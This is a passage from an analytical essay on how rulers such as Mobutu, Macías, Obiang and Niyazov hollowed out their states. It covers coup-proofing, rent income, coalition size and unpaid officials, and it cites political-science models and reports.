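Quinlivan calculates that a small group can staff a ruler's guard but is too small to fill a large army. The Alawites, the religious minority to which Syria's ruling Asad family belongs, were 12 per cent of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States had slightly more than 2 uniformed police per 1,000 people, and Northern Ireland had as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000 during its conflict. A trusted minority can therefore police a country if nearly all its men take part. A division, however, needs about 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers, which is every man aged 20 to 39 in a community of more than 70,000. A large field army must recruit from communities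 that the ruler distrusts, so he has a reason to keep it from becoming too effective.

Quinlivan's list of coup-proofing measures includes expertise in the regular army, so coup-proofing does not have to make the army incompetent. A ruler with enough money can pay for both trained specialists and loyal men to watch them, but a poorer ruler has to choose and will usually pay the loyal men first.

Coup-proofing seems to work, at least for a time. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. The last brought Hafez al-Asad to power, and he ruled until his death in 2000. Powell (2017) reviews several studies that found that "mutually suspicious" forces make coups less likely. However, *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950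 to 2013, finds that although coups became rarer over the period, a ruler who had managed to extend his time in power still ran a high risk of falling to one. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best method depends on who is plotting, because senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities.

Powell also points out that a ruler who is afraid to send his best troops away from the palace has little to send against a rebellion in the provinces. Mobutu faced this problem in 1996.

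### Why the victims do not combine

These techniques explain how a ruler weakens particular offices, but not why the people he exploits fail to unite against him. Acemoglu and colleagues address that question. In their model, a ruler faces two groups of producers, such as coffee growers and cotton growers. The groups can remove him only by acting together, and they would then set up a democracy in which they pay no tax and share the country's natural resource rents equally. Each group acts as one, so the only difficulty is getting the two groups to cooperate.

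Each round of the game runs as follows:

1. The ruler announces a tax rate and a cash transfer for each group.
2. Each group decides whether to propose removing him. If both do, chance decides which of them counts as the proposer.
3. If neither proposes it, the announced policy takes effect and the ruler stays.
4. If one group proposes it, the ruler makes a new offer to both groups. The other group then either joins the challenge, which brings democracy for good, or accepts the offer and keeps him in power.
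5. People decide how much to work, and the ruler collects the taxes.

The ruler has an advantage because he makes his new offer after he learns of the plot and can treat the two groups differently. Suppose the coffee growers propose to remove him. He stops taxing the cotton growers and gives them all the money he can find, including the rents, the foreign aid and the most he can raise by taxing the coffee growers. He keeps nothing in that round. If the cotton growers accept, he survives and goes back to taxing both groups in the next round. The coffee growers foresee this, so they never make the proposal, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

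The ruler's bribe to the cotton growers also avoids the credibility problem that weakens his promises to his vizier. The growers get their money in the same round in which they decide, and they already expect him to exploit them afterwards.

The cotton growers stay with him if

U + R + Z + F + βu/(1 − β) ≥ (U + Z/2)/(1 − β).

Here U is a group's welfare in one round without tax, and u is its welfare when the ruler taxes it at the rate that raises the most revenue. R is the tax he can take from the coffee growers, Z is the rents and F is the aid. A benefit in the next round counts β times as much as one now, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. The left side is the value of one very good round followed by exploitation forever, and the right side is the value of democracy forever. Aid appears only on the left because, in the model, donors stop paying when the ruler falls.

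Suppose U is 100, u is 25 and R is 50. These figures fit the model if people's work rises in proportion to their after-tax pay, which makes the ruler's best tax rate 50 per cent. The condition then gives the highest β at which he can tax both groups at that rate without provoking a successful challenge.

| Resources in each round | Highest β at which the ruler can tax both groups fully |
|---|---|
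| No rents or aid | 0.40 |
| Rents of 100 | 0.44 |
| Aid of 100 | 0.67 |
| Rents of 100 and aid of 100 | 0.62 |

Short horizons help the ruler because the bribe comes now and the gains from democracy come later. Aid always helps him. Rents pay for the bribe but also make democracy more attractive, because the groups would inherit them. Rents help the ruler if β is below one half, where the bribe matters more, and hurt him if it is above one half, which is why adding rents to aid lowers the figure from 0.67 to 0.62. Acemoglu and colleagues think the lower range is more realistic, because a round of the game lasts longer than a year. Their evidence is informal, mainly that resource-rich countries such as the Congo, Sierra Leone, Liberia and Nigeria have had such regimes.

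When the condition fails, the ruler can stay in power by taking less. With a β of 0.5 and no rents or aid, he would have to cut the tax rate from 50 to about 29 per cent for the cotton growers to still accept his bribe. Aid of 25 a round would let him return to 50 per cent. The same aid would help him less in a richer country, where the growers would gain more from an end to taxation, so the model links such regimes to poverty unless people are very impatient.

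The condition used here follows from the general constraint in the working paper. The paper's shortened version for two equally productive groups is missing a term. With these numbers, it would put the limit in the first row of the table at 0.5 instead of 0.4. The effects of aid, rents and patience have the same direction under both versions.

The abstract also wrongly links these regimes to greater inequality between producer groups, whereas the proof in the text shows the reverse. The richer group has more to gain from democracy and is harder to buy off, so a strong producer group restrains the ruler. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius did this. They admit that the result could reverse if the ruler could choose which group to bribe after both had agreed to remove him, since he would choose the cheaper one.

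In the model, a fair democracy would replace the ruler, but many of Mobutu's subjects had little reason to expect one. Padro i Miquel (2006), in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies*, instead models a country that has ethnic divisions and no settled way of choosing the next ruler, so people may support a bad ruler from their own group for fear of an equally bad one from another.

Neither paper models ministries, so the link to administrative decay is an analogy. An official who sounds out a colleague about a plot faces the same problem as the coffee growers, because the colleague may do better by reporting him and taking his post. A ruler who keeps good posts vacant or easy to vacate always has something to offer the colleague. In the model, the ruler only threatens to bribe and punish, but Mobutu often carried out his threats. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that some punishment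 would occur if the players were uncertain about each other.

### Mobutu's officials

*The Collapse of Zaïre* (McNulty, 1999) describes how Mobutu kept the appointment of ministers, generals and judges for himself when he centralised the state. He also brought the provinces back under a single hierarchy much like the colonial one. The political scientist Thomas Callaghy compared the result to the absolutism of early modern kings, who also sent their own agents to control the provinces. Mobutu's governors usually served outside their home regions, and he moved them often. A governor without local relatives or followers could hardly lead a secession, but he also arrived knowing few people, sometimes did not speak the language, and left before he had learned much.

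Crawford Young and Thomas Turner, quoted by Acemoglu and colleagues, tracked the regime's central leaders over its first ten years. Mobutu changed the membership of the Political Bureau, the top body of the only legal party, a dozen times. Only six people appeared on at least half of the lists, and only Mobutu stayed on it throughout. Of 212 leaders, 29 went straight from their posts to prison and Mobutu removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty, with penal sanctions, together about one in four. Few of those he jailed stayed in prison long.

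Nguza Karl-i-Bond's career shows how Mobutu could punish an official and later take him back. Nguza opposed Mobutu in the 1960s, joined him in the 1970s and became foreign minister. In 1977 Mobutu's government accused him of treason and a court sentenced him to death. He was back in government by the end of the 1970s and became prime minister, but by 1981 he was in exile, where he published a book attacking the regime. By the mid-1980s Mobutu had taken him back and sent him to Washington as ambassador. In the 1990s Nguza led a party in Shaba with separatist leanings. Reno argues that Mobutu could not control this party but could use it to keep the province's minerals from his rivals in the capital.

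Winsome Leslie, another scholar of Zaire, reported that the country's elite saw the disorder as a rational policy of "organized disorganization," while the World Bank and the IMF took it for mismanagement. Her account supports the view that Mobutu knew what his methods did to the administration, but it does not prove that he planned all the disorder. Much of it probably came from theft and unpaid officials.

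Mobutu distrusted the army too, so he kept it fairly weak and relied on the French and the Belgians when he needed troops who could fight. By 1990 he needed force against a growing opposition, but an effective unit could have removed him. He let the army loot instead, and could do little more than incite soldiers whom he no longer paid.

Mobutu then relied on a few separate forces. General Kpama Baramoto commanded the Civil Guard, which had 10,000 men and ran gold and diamond mines in the east. The Special Presidential Division, which stayed loyal during the army mutinies of 1991 and 1992, shipped cobalt out of Shaba. Each unit guarded its own business and watched the others, so they were unlikely to combine against him. According to Reno, Mobutu favoured this arrangement because it did not need a chain of command, which could have developed interests of its own. He chose civilian partners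 for similar reasons. Kengo wa Dondo, prime minister from 1994, had a Polish father and a part-Rwandan mother, so he had no ethnic base from which to challenge the president.

Mobutu also set local populations against one another. In Shaba his governor and allies drove out perhaps a million people from Kasai, the home region of his main opponent. In the east he and his associates supported attacks on people of Rwandan descent, and in 1996 the government supported a decree to strip those of Tutsi ancestry of their citizenship. McNulty argues that this last attempt to divide people provoked the revolt that led to Mobutu's overthrow. The regular army, which Mobutu had made too weak to overthrow him, was collapsing, and almost all the organised resistance to the revolt came from mercenaries, exiled Rwandan soldiers and militias and, towards the end, Angolan rebels who had bases in Zaire.

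### Macías and the educated

Mobutu dismissed officials and later brought them back, but Macías killed his or drove them out. Macías, a former clerk in the Spanish colonial service, had reportedly failed its examinations more than once. Within six months of independence in October 1968, he announced that he had foiled a coup. His foreign minister, Atanasio Ndongo, died in the aftermath, as did Bonifacio Ondó Edú, who had led the autonomous government before independence and run against Macías for the presidency. Macías banned all parties except his own in 1970 and became president for life in 1972. By most accounts, few members of his first cabinet outlived his rule.

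The purge then spread from politicians to anyone with an education. Macías banned the word "intellectual", and his government harassed teachers and closed the church schools. He later outlawed the Catholic Church. According to exiles' accounts, about a hundred senior officials petitioned him to change course in 1976, and he had them arrested and many died. He also reportedly moved what remained of the national treasury to his home district. The relatives he had appointed had much less training than the people who had died or gone into exile.

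Nobody knows how many people died. Chehabi and Linz give a common figure of at least 50,000, but other estimates run from about 20,000 to 80,000, in a population of roughly 300,000. The estimates differ partly because some seem to include deaths from hunger, disease and forced labour as well as killings, and partly because no working office registered deaths. Exile groups and the government that replaced Macías also had reasons to prefer high figures. The number of exiles, usually given as about 100,000 or a third of the population, is also uncertain, because many people crossed into Cameroon or Gabon without being counted by any official.

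Fear of rivals can explain why Macías killed Ndongo and Ondó Edú, but it explains his persecution of teachers less well. He may have persecuted them because the country had so few educated people that anyone able to run a ministry could also have helped form another government. Some people who knew Macías thought he was mentally ill, and he seems to have personally resented educated people. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the surviving evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

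Destroying the administration did not protect Macías from his own guards. In 1979 he had several officers executed, including Obiang's brother. Obiang commanded the National Guard, which gave him the troops he needed for his coup. Quinlivan lists family loyalty first among protections against a coup, and Macías had it until he began killing his own relatives. After the coup, Obiang brought in Moroccan soldiers as his guards because they belonged to no clan in the country.

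## Revenue that needs no working state, and officials left unpaid

A ruler may stop repairing a road or paying a village nurse because he has no reason to spend money on them. Fear of being overthrown does not explain this neglect. He needs revenue and the support of the people who keep him in power. If he depends on a few hundred supporters and gets his revenue from a mine, an oil field or foreign aid, he can neglect the rest of the country without losing either.

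### Cash for a few or a road for everyone

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, trace the quality of government to the size of a leader's winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, by their account, it was the Republican Guard and his own clan. A leader can keep his coalition content with private goods, which only its members enjoy, such as cash, business favours and protection from the law. He can also provide public goods, such as public health and schooling, which benefit everyone.

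Suppose a ruler has revenue of 1,000 and needs the support of 100 people in a country of a million. If he divides the money among his supporters, each gets 10. If he spends it on roads, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth 1. The supporters prefer the cash, although the roads would be worth a thousand times their cost to the country as a whole. If he needed the support of all million people, the cash would come to only 0.001 each, so he would build the roads. The two options are worth the same to supporters when he needs 1,000 of them.

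The ruler with 100 supporters can keep most of the 1,000. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* described the leader's task as paying his coalition just enough that its members would not do better with a rival. That amount depends on what a rival can offer, and lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give the algebra. A rival cannot promise in advance which hundred people he will reward. If he might choose any of the million, a supporter who defects to him has one chance in 10,000 of a place in his coalition. A promise of 10 to each member is then worth only 0.001 to the defector, so the rival does better to promise the road, which is worth 1. The ruler can beat that by paying each supporter slightly more than 1, which costs about 100 and leaves him nearly 900.

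In a junta where only 200 officers count, a defector would have an even chance of a place under the new leader. The rival's promise of cash would be worth 5 to him, and the ruler would have to spend about 500. A ruler with a small coalition therefore gains from a large pool of people who could replace its members. Mobutu's party counted every Zairian as a member from birth.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared how long leaders lasted under good and bad policies, measuring bad policy by the black-market premium, the gap between the official and street prices of foreign currency. A large gap lets favoured people buy dollars cheaply from the central bank and resell them at a profit. Among leaders with small coalitions, those in the quarter of countries with the largest gaps had a one in ten chance of lasting at least 19 years. Those who kept out of wars and achieved income growth in the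 top quarter had the same chance of lasting at least 13.5 years. The good performers did slightly better early on, with half lasting at least five years, compared with four for the bad performers. The comparison does not prove that bad policy kept leaders in office, because long rule may itself produce black markets.

Their measure of coalition size is also rough. It awards up to four points for features such as civilian government and competition for the leadership, most of which come from a standard index of democracy. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the theory's main book had not controlled for democracy properly. The book removed from the democracy score everything that coalition size could account for and used only the remainder as a control, so whatever the two had in common counted as an effect of coalition size. When Clarke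 and Stone used an ordinary control, the estimated effect of a larger coalition on government spending changed from positive to negative, and most of the book's important findings no longer held.

In a 2008 reply (abstract on ScienceGate), Morrow and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts public and private goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a new measure built from a different database. It generally accounted for 30 measures of government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type did, including among dictatorships alone, which is the most relevant comparison for Zaire and Equatorial Guinea. Two of the theory's originators ran this test, though, and a better statistical fit does not show that small coalitions cause bad services.

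A small coalition cannot by itself explain why services get worse if it was small from the start. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, argue that time in office also matters. In their data, leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they rule, and private goods such as opportunities for corruption make up a growing share of what they hand out. These effects are smaller than those of coalition size, but they fit a regime that turns from building to plundering.

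The road in the example is a public good, but many real roads are partly private goods. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that Tanzanian districts with smaller coalitions, where the president needed fewer votes, got more maize vouchers and more road construction. Districts with larger coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. A road can reward the contractor who builds it and the few people whose land it reaches, so a ruler with a small coalition may build many roads.

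### What taxes require and rents do not

The example also leaves out tax revenue, which could give the ruler a reason to build the road that has nothing to do with his supporters. A road worth 1 to each of a million people is worth a million in all. If the ruler could collect a tenth of that in tax, he would get back 100,000 for the 1,000 he spent, and could pay his hundred supporters far more than 10 each. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1990s that a secure autocrat who lives off taxes has this kind of stake in his subjects' prosperity, however selfish he is.

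To collect that tenth, the ruler needs a good deal of the state that Weber described. A land tax requires surveyors to map the fields and clerks to keep a register of owners. An income tax requires employers who keep accounts and auditors who can read them, so it also requires schools. A tax on coffee exports requires roads to the port, officials who weigh the sacks honestly and a price that makes the crop worth growing. The ruler wants all this for his treasury, but villagers benefit from much of it too. The land register protects their title to their fields, and they can use the roads to reach a hospital.

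Rents, the income a ruler receives without taxing a productive population, require very little administration. An offshore oil company brings its own engineers and generators and pays into a bank account. The ruler needs someone to negotiate the contract and soldiers to guard the terminal. Foreign aid is similar, although donors may ask for accounts or run clinics themselves. Wealth produced by AI systems might one day provide the same kind of income.

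Oil rents alone do not explain why a ruler lets the tax office decay, since a greedy one would presumably still want tax revenue, but they make him need it less. A tax service costs money for years before it yields much, and the people who pay most of the tax can bargain with him over it. It is also the kind of ministry that a ruler like Mobutu preferred to keep weak. A ruler with oil can avoid these costs and risks, which a ruler with no other income has to accept. If the oil then runs out, he cannot quickly return to taxation because he no longer has the surveyors, the registers or the roads.

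### Zaire's budget

Rulers had drawn revenue from the Congo without serving its people long before Mobutu. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, to illustrate their theory because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he depended on an elected parliament, and he backed public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo Free State, his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, he depended only on his armed force and its officers. He took ivory and rubber by forced labour and built roads only where they helped move rubber to market. The comparison cannot separate the effect of his coalition's size from the effects of colonial racism and of ruling from another continent.

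Mobutu did collect taxes in his early years, much of them on farm exports. In November 1973 he nationalised farms and trading firms, mostly foreign-owned, and gave them to loyal associates, most of whom, Reno writes, had no management experience. These gifts were private goods in the theory's sense, and they shrank his tax base. Farm products fell from 28 per cent of export earnings when he took power in 1965 to about 6 per cent in 1990. By Reno's figures, taxes on farm trade fell from 61 per cent of state revenue in 1973 to 28 per cent in 1978. The 1973 figure looks high for a country that exported so much copper, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

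The regime also drove farmers who were still producing for export to stop selling to the state. In 1985 the state coffee board paid them seven cents a kilogram, while smugglers paid 42. Farmers sold to the smugglers or grew only their own food, and most of the marketing boards had disappeared by the early 1990s.

Minerals and foreign money replaced the lost taxes. In 1986 state firms exported copper, cobalt, zinc and diamonds worth $1.15 billion, and Mobutu received $448 million in aid. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, drew up 14 stabilisation programmes for Zaire between 1976 and 1990. Mobutu spent some of the foreign finance on projects that suited his backers. One of these, a dam on the Congo River with a power line to the Shaba mines, cost $1.5 billion in 1983 alone. Power stations near the mines would have been cheaper,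 but the project gave contracts to foreign firms whose governments had helped him against revolts in Shaba.

With this income, according to Reno, Mobutu could safely abandon clinics, schools and public works that did little to keep him in power. The reports of Zaire's central bank give each item's share of government spending:

| Year | President | Agriculture | Social services |
|---|---|---|---|
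| 1972 | 28% | 29.3% | 17.5% |
| 1980 | 33% | 42% | 11% |
| 1986 | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| 1988 | 49% | 18% | 4% |
| 1990 | 80% | 11% | 2% |
| 1992 | 95% | 4% | nil |

Social services had lost more than half their share of the budget by 1986, when foreign money was still plentiful. The president's share rose slowly until 1986 and steeply afterwards, as Mobutu used the budget to replace income he was losing elsewhere. While his share was growing, recorded trade and aid together fell from $3.2 billion in 1990 to $1.1 billion in 1993, and aid alone fell from $823 million to $178 million.

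The World Bank gave a much lower figure, 64.7 per cent, for the share of the budget reserved for Mobutu's discretionary spending. A former Zairian official told Reno in 1996 that creditors wanted to present Mobutu's corruption in the best possible light, so that observers would believe he might still reform and repay his debts. This is one man's account, and the figures may simply describe different years. The Bank's figure comes from the same page of its *World Development Report 1992* that Reno cites for Zaire's social spending in 1990, so it may also describe 1990, when the president's share in the central bank's reports was 80 per cent, not 95. The World Bank and the central bank may also have counted different things as the president's money. Even by the World Bank's figure, Mobutu controlled almost two-thirds of the budget.

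By about 1985, twenty-five years after independence, only 15 per cent of the roads the Belgians had left in Zaire were still passable. The budget then still allotted roughly 30 per cent to agriculture, so the official shares overstate what reached the countryside. As the roads and railways failed, Shaba and Kasai came to trade more with neighbouring countries to the south than with the rest of Zaire. Reno adds that this isolation, like the rivalry between the armed units, made a joint mutiny against Mobutu less likely.

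Some infrastructure survived where a powerful man or a company needed it. In 1996 a mining company, Barrick Gold, paid to refurbish the airport at Bunia, in the north-east, because its partner there, General Baramoto, would not spend his own money on it. In the diamond city of Mbuji-Mayi, the state mining company helped to pay for a university that opened in 1990, and the city's leaders planned to enlarge a nearby hydroelectric station. Reno explains that these leaders had to provide services because they valued popular support. Their behaviour fits the winning-coalition argument and shows that people in Zaire could still organise public services when someone with money had a reason to pay for them.

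### How unpaid officials come to live off the public

When a government's leaders steal its money, employees as far down as village nurses can go unpaid. Erwin Blumenthal, a retired official of West Germany's central bank, saw this process begin in Zaire, where the IMF placed him in the central bank in 1978. He left after about a year and wrote a confidential report, which became public in 1982. The report described a presidency that drew on the state's foreign currency as if it were its own, and concluded that Zaire's creditors had no prospect of being repaid. Lenders were not deterred, and the IMF disbursed $1.3 billion to Mobutu's government in the five years from 1983.

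When the president takes money that the budget needs, the government can print more to cover its wage bill. Prices then rise, and a salary that once fed a family buys a few days' food. Pay also starts to come late, and officers and senior officials keep part of it before it reaches their subordinates. McNulty reports that by the last years of Mobutu's rule, the staff of the few surviving schools and hospitals went unpaid for months or years.

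Few officials resign from an unpaid post, because they can still make money from it. A clerk can charge traders for a stamp they need, and a soldier can extort money with his gun. Mobutu acknowledged this in a 1977 speech, complaining that everything in Zaire was for sale and that anyone with a little public power used it to get money. Zairians joked that they lived under "Article 15", an imaginary clause of the constitution that told citizens to fend for themselves.

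In *The Real Economy of Zaire* (1991), the anthropologist Janet MacGaffey and her colleagues found that wages covered only part of household spending and that families made up the rest by trading, farming, smuggling and taking bribes. An official who spends the morning trading is away from his desk, so the public has to find him as well as pay him. Nurses sold medicines that patients should have received free. From the early 1990s, parents paid teachers' wages through fees that the schools collected. These fees kept many schools open but excluded children whose parents could not pay.

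Michael Schatzberg, a political scientist who did fieldwork in north-western Zaire in the 1970s, compared the state to a bandit. In his account, soldiers and local officials took money and goods from villagers at markets and on the roads. This does more damage than an ordinary tax. Suppose a farmer's maize would sell in town for 100 and costs him 60 to grow and carry there. A single tax of 20 would leave 20 each for him and the state. If four groups of soldiers along the road each demand 15, they would take 60, more than his profit of 40, so he stays at home and the soldiers and the state get nothing. No group has much reason to ask for less, because the next one may take whatever it leaves.

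Extortion then spreads up the hierarchy. A soldier who collects money at a roadblock has to share it with the officer who posted him there, so the officer has no reason to stop him and gives the best positions to those who pay most. Officials also gain from making rules harder to follow, since they can charge for each document a person lacks. To avoid the state, people stop registering births and land sales and smuggle their coffee over the border at night. The government loses records and taxes, which leaves it even less able to pay its staff.

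This arrangement appeals strongly to a ruler who lives off rents because his officials cost him almost nothing. They live much as Weber's patrimonial servants did, except that Zaire's government never openly granted them a right to what they collected. The arrangement is dangerous when the unpaid officials have guns. Reno reports that the army shrank from 70,000 men in the mid-1980s to about 20,000 by the early 1990s as unpaid soldiers left. Those who stayed could take what they wanted by force.

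In September 1991 paratroopers near Kinshasa's airport mutinied over their pay and began to loot the city. Other units and many civilians joined in, the looting spread to other towns, and France and Belgium sent troops to evacuate foreigners. McNulty believes that the regime deliberately provoked the riots, but the soldiers also had a real grievance. Mobutu then tried to pay the army with new banknotes. He bought them from a German printer, bypassing the transitional legislature that his rival Étienne Tshisekedi led, and a note for five million zaires appeared in late 1992. Traders refused it, and when soldiers found in January 1993 that their wages bought nothing, they rioted and looted again. Hundreds of people died, and the French ambassador was shot dead in Kinshasa.

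The looting also hurt Mobutu's own income. Many foreign technicians left, banks collapsed, and mining machinery stopped because nobody maintained it. Recorded copper exports fell from $892 million in 1990 to $136 million in 1993. Copper and cobalt give a ruler rents, but mining them takes electricity, railways and skilled crews. Mobutu had already taken $400 million from the state copper company and refused to let anyone audit its books, which was the immediate reason the World Bank broke with him.

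### Oil money in Equatorial Guinea

Obiang's rents have depended much less on the condition of his country. Equatorial Guinea's large oil fields lie offshore, foreign companies run them, and production grew quickly from the mid-1990s. The oil made one of Africa's poorest countries one of its richest per head within about a decade. Zaire's neglect of its services worsened as the money ran out, but Obiang spent little on health or schools even as his revenue grew.

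In July 2004 a United States Senate subcommittee reported that Riggs Bank in Washington had held more than 60 accounts and deposits for Equatorial Guinea's government, its officials and their relatives, with balances of up to $700 million. Oil companies paid into a government account from which Obiang could withdraw money if his son or nephew also signed. Riggs staff also accepted nearly $13 million in cash for accounts that Obiang and his wife controlled. The bank pleaded guilty in 2005 to a criminal charge of failing to report suspicious transactions. Obiang and one relative could spend the state's main income without a working finance ministry, so he had little need to build one.

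Human Rights Watch reported in *Well Oiled* (2009) that Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the president's eldest son and now his vice-president, had spent about $43 million on houses and cars between 2004 and 2007, slightly more than the government spent on education in 2005. Its later report, *Manna From Heaven?* (2017), used the government's own figures for 2008 and 2011, the years with available data. Health and education together received 2 to 3 per cent of the budget, while large construction projects received about 80 per cent. About half the population lacked clean water in 2011, as in 1995.

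The government spent four-fifths of its budget on construction, and Human Rights Watch found that senior officials, including members of the president's family, had stakes in companies that won the contracts. Much of the building was therefore a way to pay a few people, as the Tanzanian roads were, and counting every road as a public good would overstate the government's generosity. The programme included a new capital in the rainforest, far from where most people lived.

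Macías's purge of the educated left Obiang with almost no doctors or teachers at the start of his rule, but it does not explain why services were still poor in 2011. By then the government had been rich for more than a decade, and a school can train a nurse in about three years. Oil companies showed that better services were possible. They had staff to protect on Bioko, the island where the capital stands, and from 2004 a group led by Marathon Oil paid for a malaria programme there. Child deaths on the island fell sharply.

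Equatorial Guinea's oil is now running down. The economy shrank by an estimated 6.4 per cent in 2025 and is smaller than it was in 2005, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026). The IMF projects a further fall of 2.7 per cent in 2026. Its staff write that years of limited investment in education, health and social protection have held back the skills other industries would need.

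Equatorial Guinea's income per head is still $17,567 at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices. Yet life expectancy is 63.7 years and the country ranks 133rd of 193 on the United Nations' index of income, health and schooling, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026* (2026), a set of country reports. About half of the population is poor, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), and social spending is low compared with similar countries. Figures per head are uncertain because population estimates differ, with 1.9 million in the Bertelsmann report and 1.683 million on the country page of the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea*.

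The revenue figures fit the argument about rents closely. In 2024 the government received revenue worth 14.5 per cent of GDP from oil and gas and 3.4 per cent from everything else, although the rest of the economy produced more than two-thirds of GDP. The state's accounts were also in disorder. A count in 2022 found almost 1,100 government bank accounts, which the authorities had cut to fewer than 800 by late 2025. The government has refused to publish officials' asset declarations, although its 2021 anti-corruption law requires publication, and has promised a report on oil and gas payments instead.

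If rents allow a ruler to neglect tax collection, he should take more interest in it as they shrink, and the government has begun to do so. A new tax law took effect in January 2025, and the authorities have cancelled customs exemptions outside the oil and gas sector and simplified tax returns. They also provide free health care for some vulnerable groups and have abolished fares on public school buses. These steps may owe as much to the IMF's conditions as to the loss of oil income, since the government hopes to qualify for a loan. The results are small so far. Oil and gas revenue is projected to fall from 27.4 per cent of the non-oil economy in 2023 to 14.8 per cent in 2026, while other revenue, apart from interest, rises only from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent.

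## Government by personal decree: health and schools in Niyazov's Turkmenistan

Saparmurat Niyazov also relied on rents, mainly from natural gas. He let clinics and schools run short of money and dismantled parts of them by order, sometimes with a few remarks at a meeting or on television. Gas income was rising at the time, and the Soviet Union had left trained doctors and teachers in the rural districts, so neither poverty nor a lack of able staff forced him to do it.

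### Deciding without advice

In most governments, a plan to dismiss a third of the country's health workers has to get past many people. Ministry staff estimate which wards will close, finance officials check the savings, and members of parliament hear from their constituents. If the plan goes ahead anyway, newspapers report the first deaths. These people may be slow or mistaken, but together they stop some bad ideas and expose others after they take effect.

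Niyazov ruled mainly by decree, and a People's Council of about 2,500 members adopted his proposals unanimously, according to Bohr's *Turkmenistan* (2007), a chapter of Freedom House's yearly survey of post-communist countries. The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 2005* (2006) states that he made all the important decisions and many minor ones. Officials eager to please him also haphazardly treated his remarks as law. The International Crisis Group's *Turkmenistan after Niyazov* (2007) gives as examples his reported dislike of opera, gold teeth, beards on young men and make-up on newsreaders.

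Officials who brought Niyazov bad news took a risk. In 2005 the head of the state grain association, Tachmyrat Shyhberdiyev, reportedly told him that the harvest was smaller than the media had announced. Niyazov demoted him, the authorities accused him of embezzlement and detained him for a time, and he then lost his government job. In autumn 2006 the governors of all five regions reported that they had finished sowing the winter wheat, but farmers had sown less than half the target. Niyazov dismissed all five, and reports of bread shortages and panic buying followed.

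Suppose a governor who admits that he has missed his target has an 80 per cent chance of dismissal. If he lies, he is in trouble only if he is still in office when the shortage shows and somebody traces it to him. If each has a 50 per cent chance, his risk is 25 per cent. He does better to lie unless lying is punished more than three times as severely as telling the truth. Frequent reshuffles make lying safer, because he will probably have left before anyone finds out.

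Niyazov dismissed some 60 deputy prime ministers in the 15 years to 2006. In April 2006 he warned the chairman of the central bank that four previous chairmen were in prison and a fifth was a fugitive. Bohr sees the purges as a way of keeping rivals weak, as Trujillo's and Mobutu's were. She writes that they accelerated from 2000, and that governors who expected short terms enriched themselves and neglected their regions.

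The health ministry was an exception to the turnover among senior officials, which therefore cannot explain what happened to the hospitals. Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, a dentist, became minister in 1997 and survived every purge until he succeeded Niyazov. From 2001 he was also the deputy prime minister responsible for health, science and education. The International Crisis Group could not tell how much of the policy was his, because Niyazov gave subordinates little room to act on their own.

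### Fifteen thousand health workers

*The effects of dictatorship on health* (Rechel and McKee, 2007) gives the fullest account of the health system. Rechel and McKee telephoned exiles and staff of embassies, aid agencies and international organisations for an earlier report, then updated it in February 2007 by searching medical databases, United Nations documents and news reports. They did not survey patients or inspect hospitals, some of their claims come from opposition websites, and exiles had reasons to stress the worst. Their evidence is therefore better for establishing what Niyazov ordered than how many people died as a result.

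In January 2004 Niyazov signed a decree to dismiss 15,000 health workers, about a third of the medical workforce, from 1 March. They included doctors, nurses, midwives and orderlies, and he meant to replace them with military conscripts who had no medical training. According to the decree, the dismissals would encourage the "effective use" of the remaining staff and a move to private or partly self-financing care. Critics thought he wanted to hide a budget shortfall. Bohr suggests that such shortfalls more likely arose because Niyazov was diverting ever more of the income from gas, oil and cotton to a special presidential fund in foreign banks.

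Soon after deciding on the dismissals, Niyazov announced a new building for the health ministry, shaped like the snake that symbolises medicine. The ministry was to pay the $12 million cost from its own budget. The U.S. State Department put the minimum monthly wage for state employees in 2005 at about $40 to $60. At that rate, $12 million would have paid the 15,000 dismissed workers for more than a year.

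A midwife in the capital, Ashgabat, asked whether young people without training could deliver babies or give injections. A nurse said that managers usually dismissed women who had taken a lot of sick leave, who tended to be mothers of young children. One trained doctor already working as a nurse lost even that job to a conscript. These accounts confirm that hospitals dismissed staff and used soldiers, but nobody outside the government could count how many.

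Niyazov also made patients pay more. The January decree extended fees to more services, and clinics for eyes, teeth, skin, the heart and the digestive system began charging in March 2004. He announced a large reduction in these fees in 2005. A December 2004 decree had required local hospitals and clinics to fund themselves. Patients paid half the cost when they were treated, and insurance covered the rest. Specialists therefore profited from prescribing expensive procedures, while the pay of nurses and general surgeons fell.

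### Forbidden diagnoses

In the spring of 2004, according to an opposition website and an exile group, health officials secretly banned doctors from mentioning tuberculosis, measles, dysentery, cholera and hepatitis in any document, including death certificates. Rechel and McKee treat the ban as unproven and point out that the government kept publishing tuberculosis figures. If the ban existed, officials did not apply it consistently.

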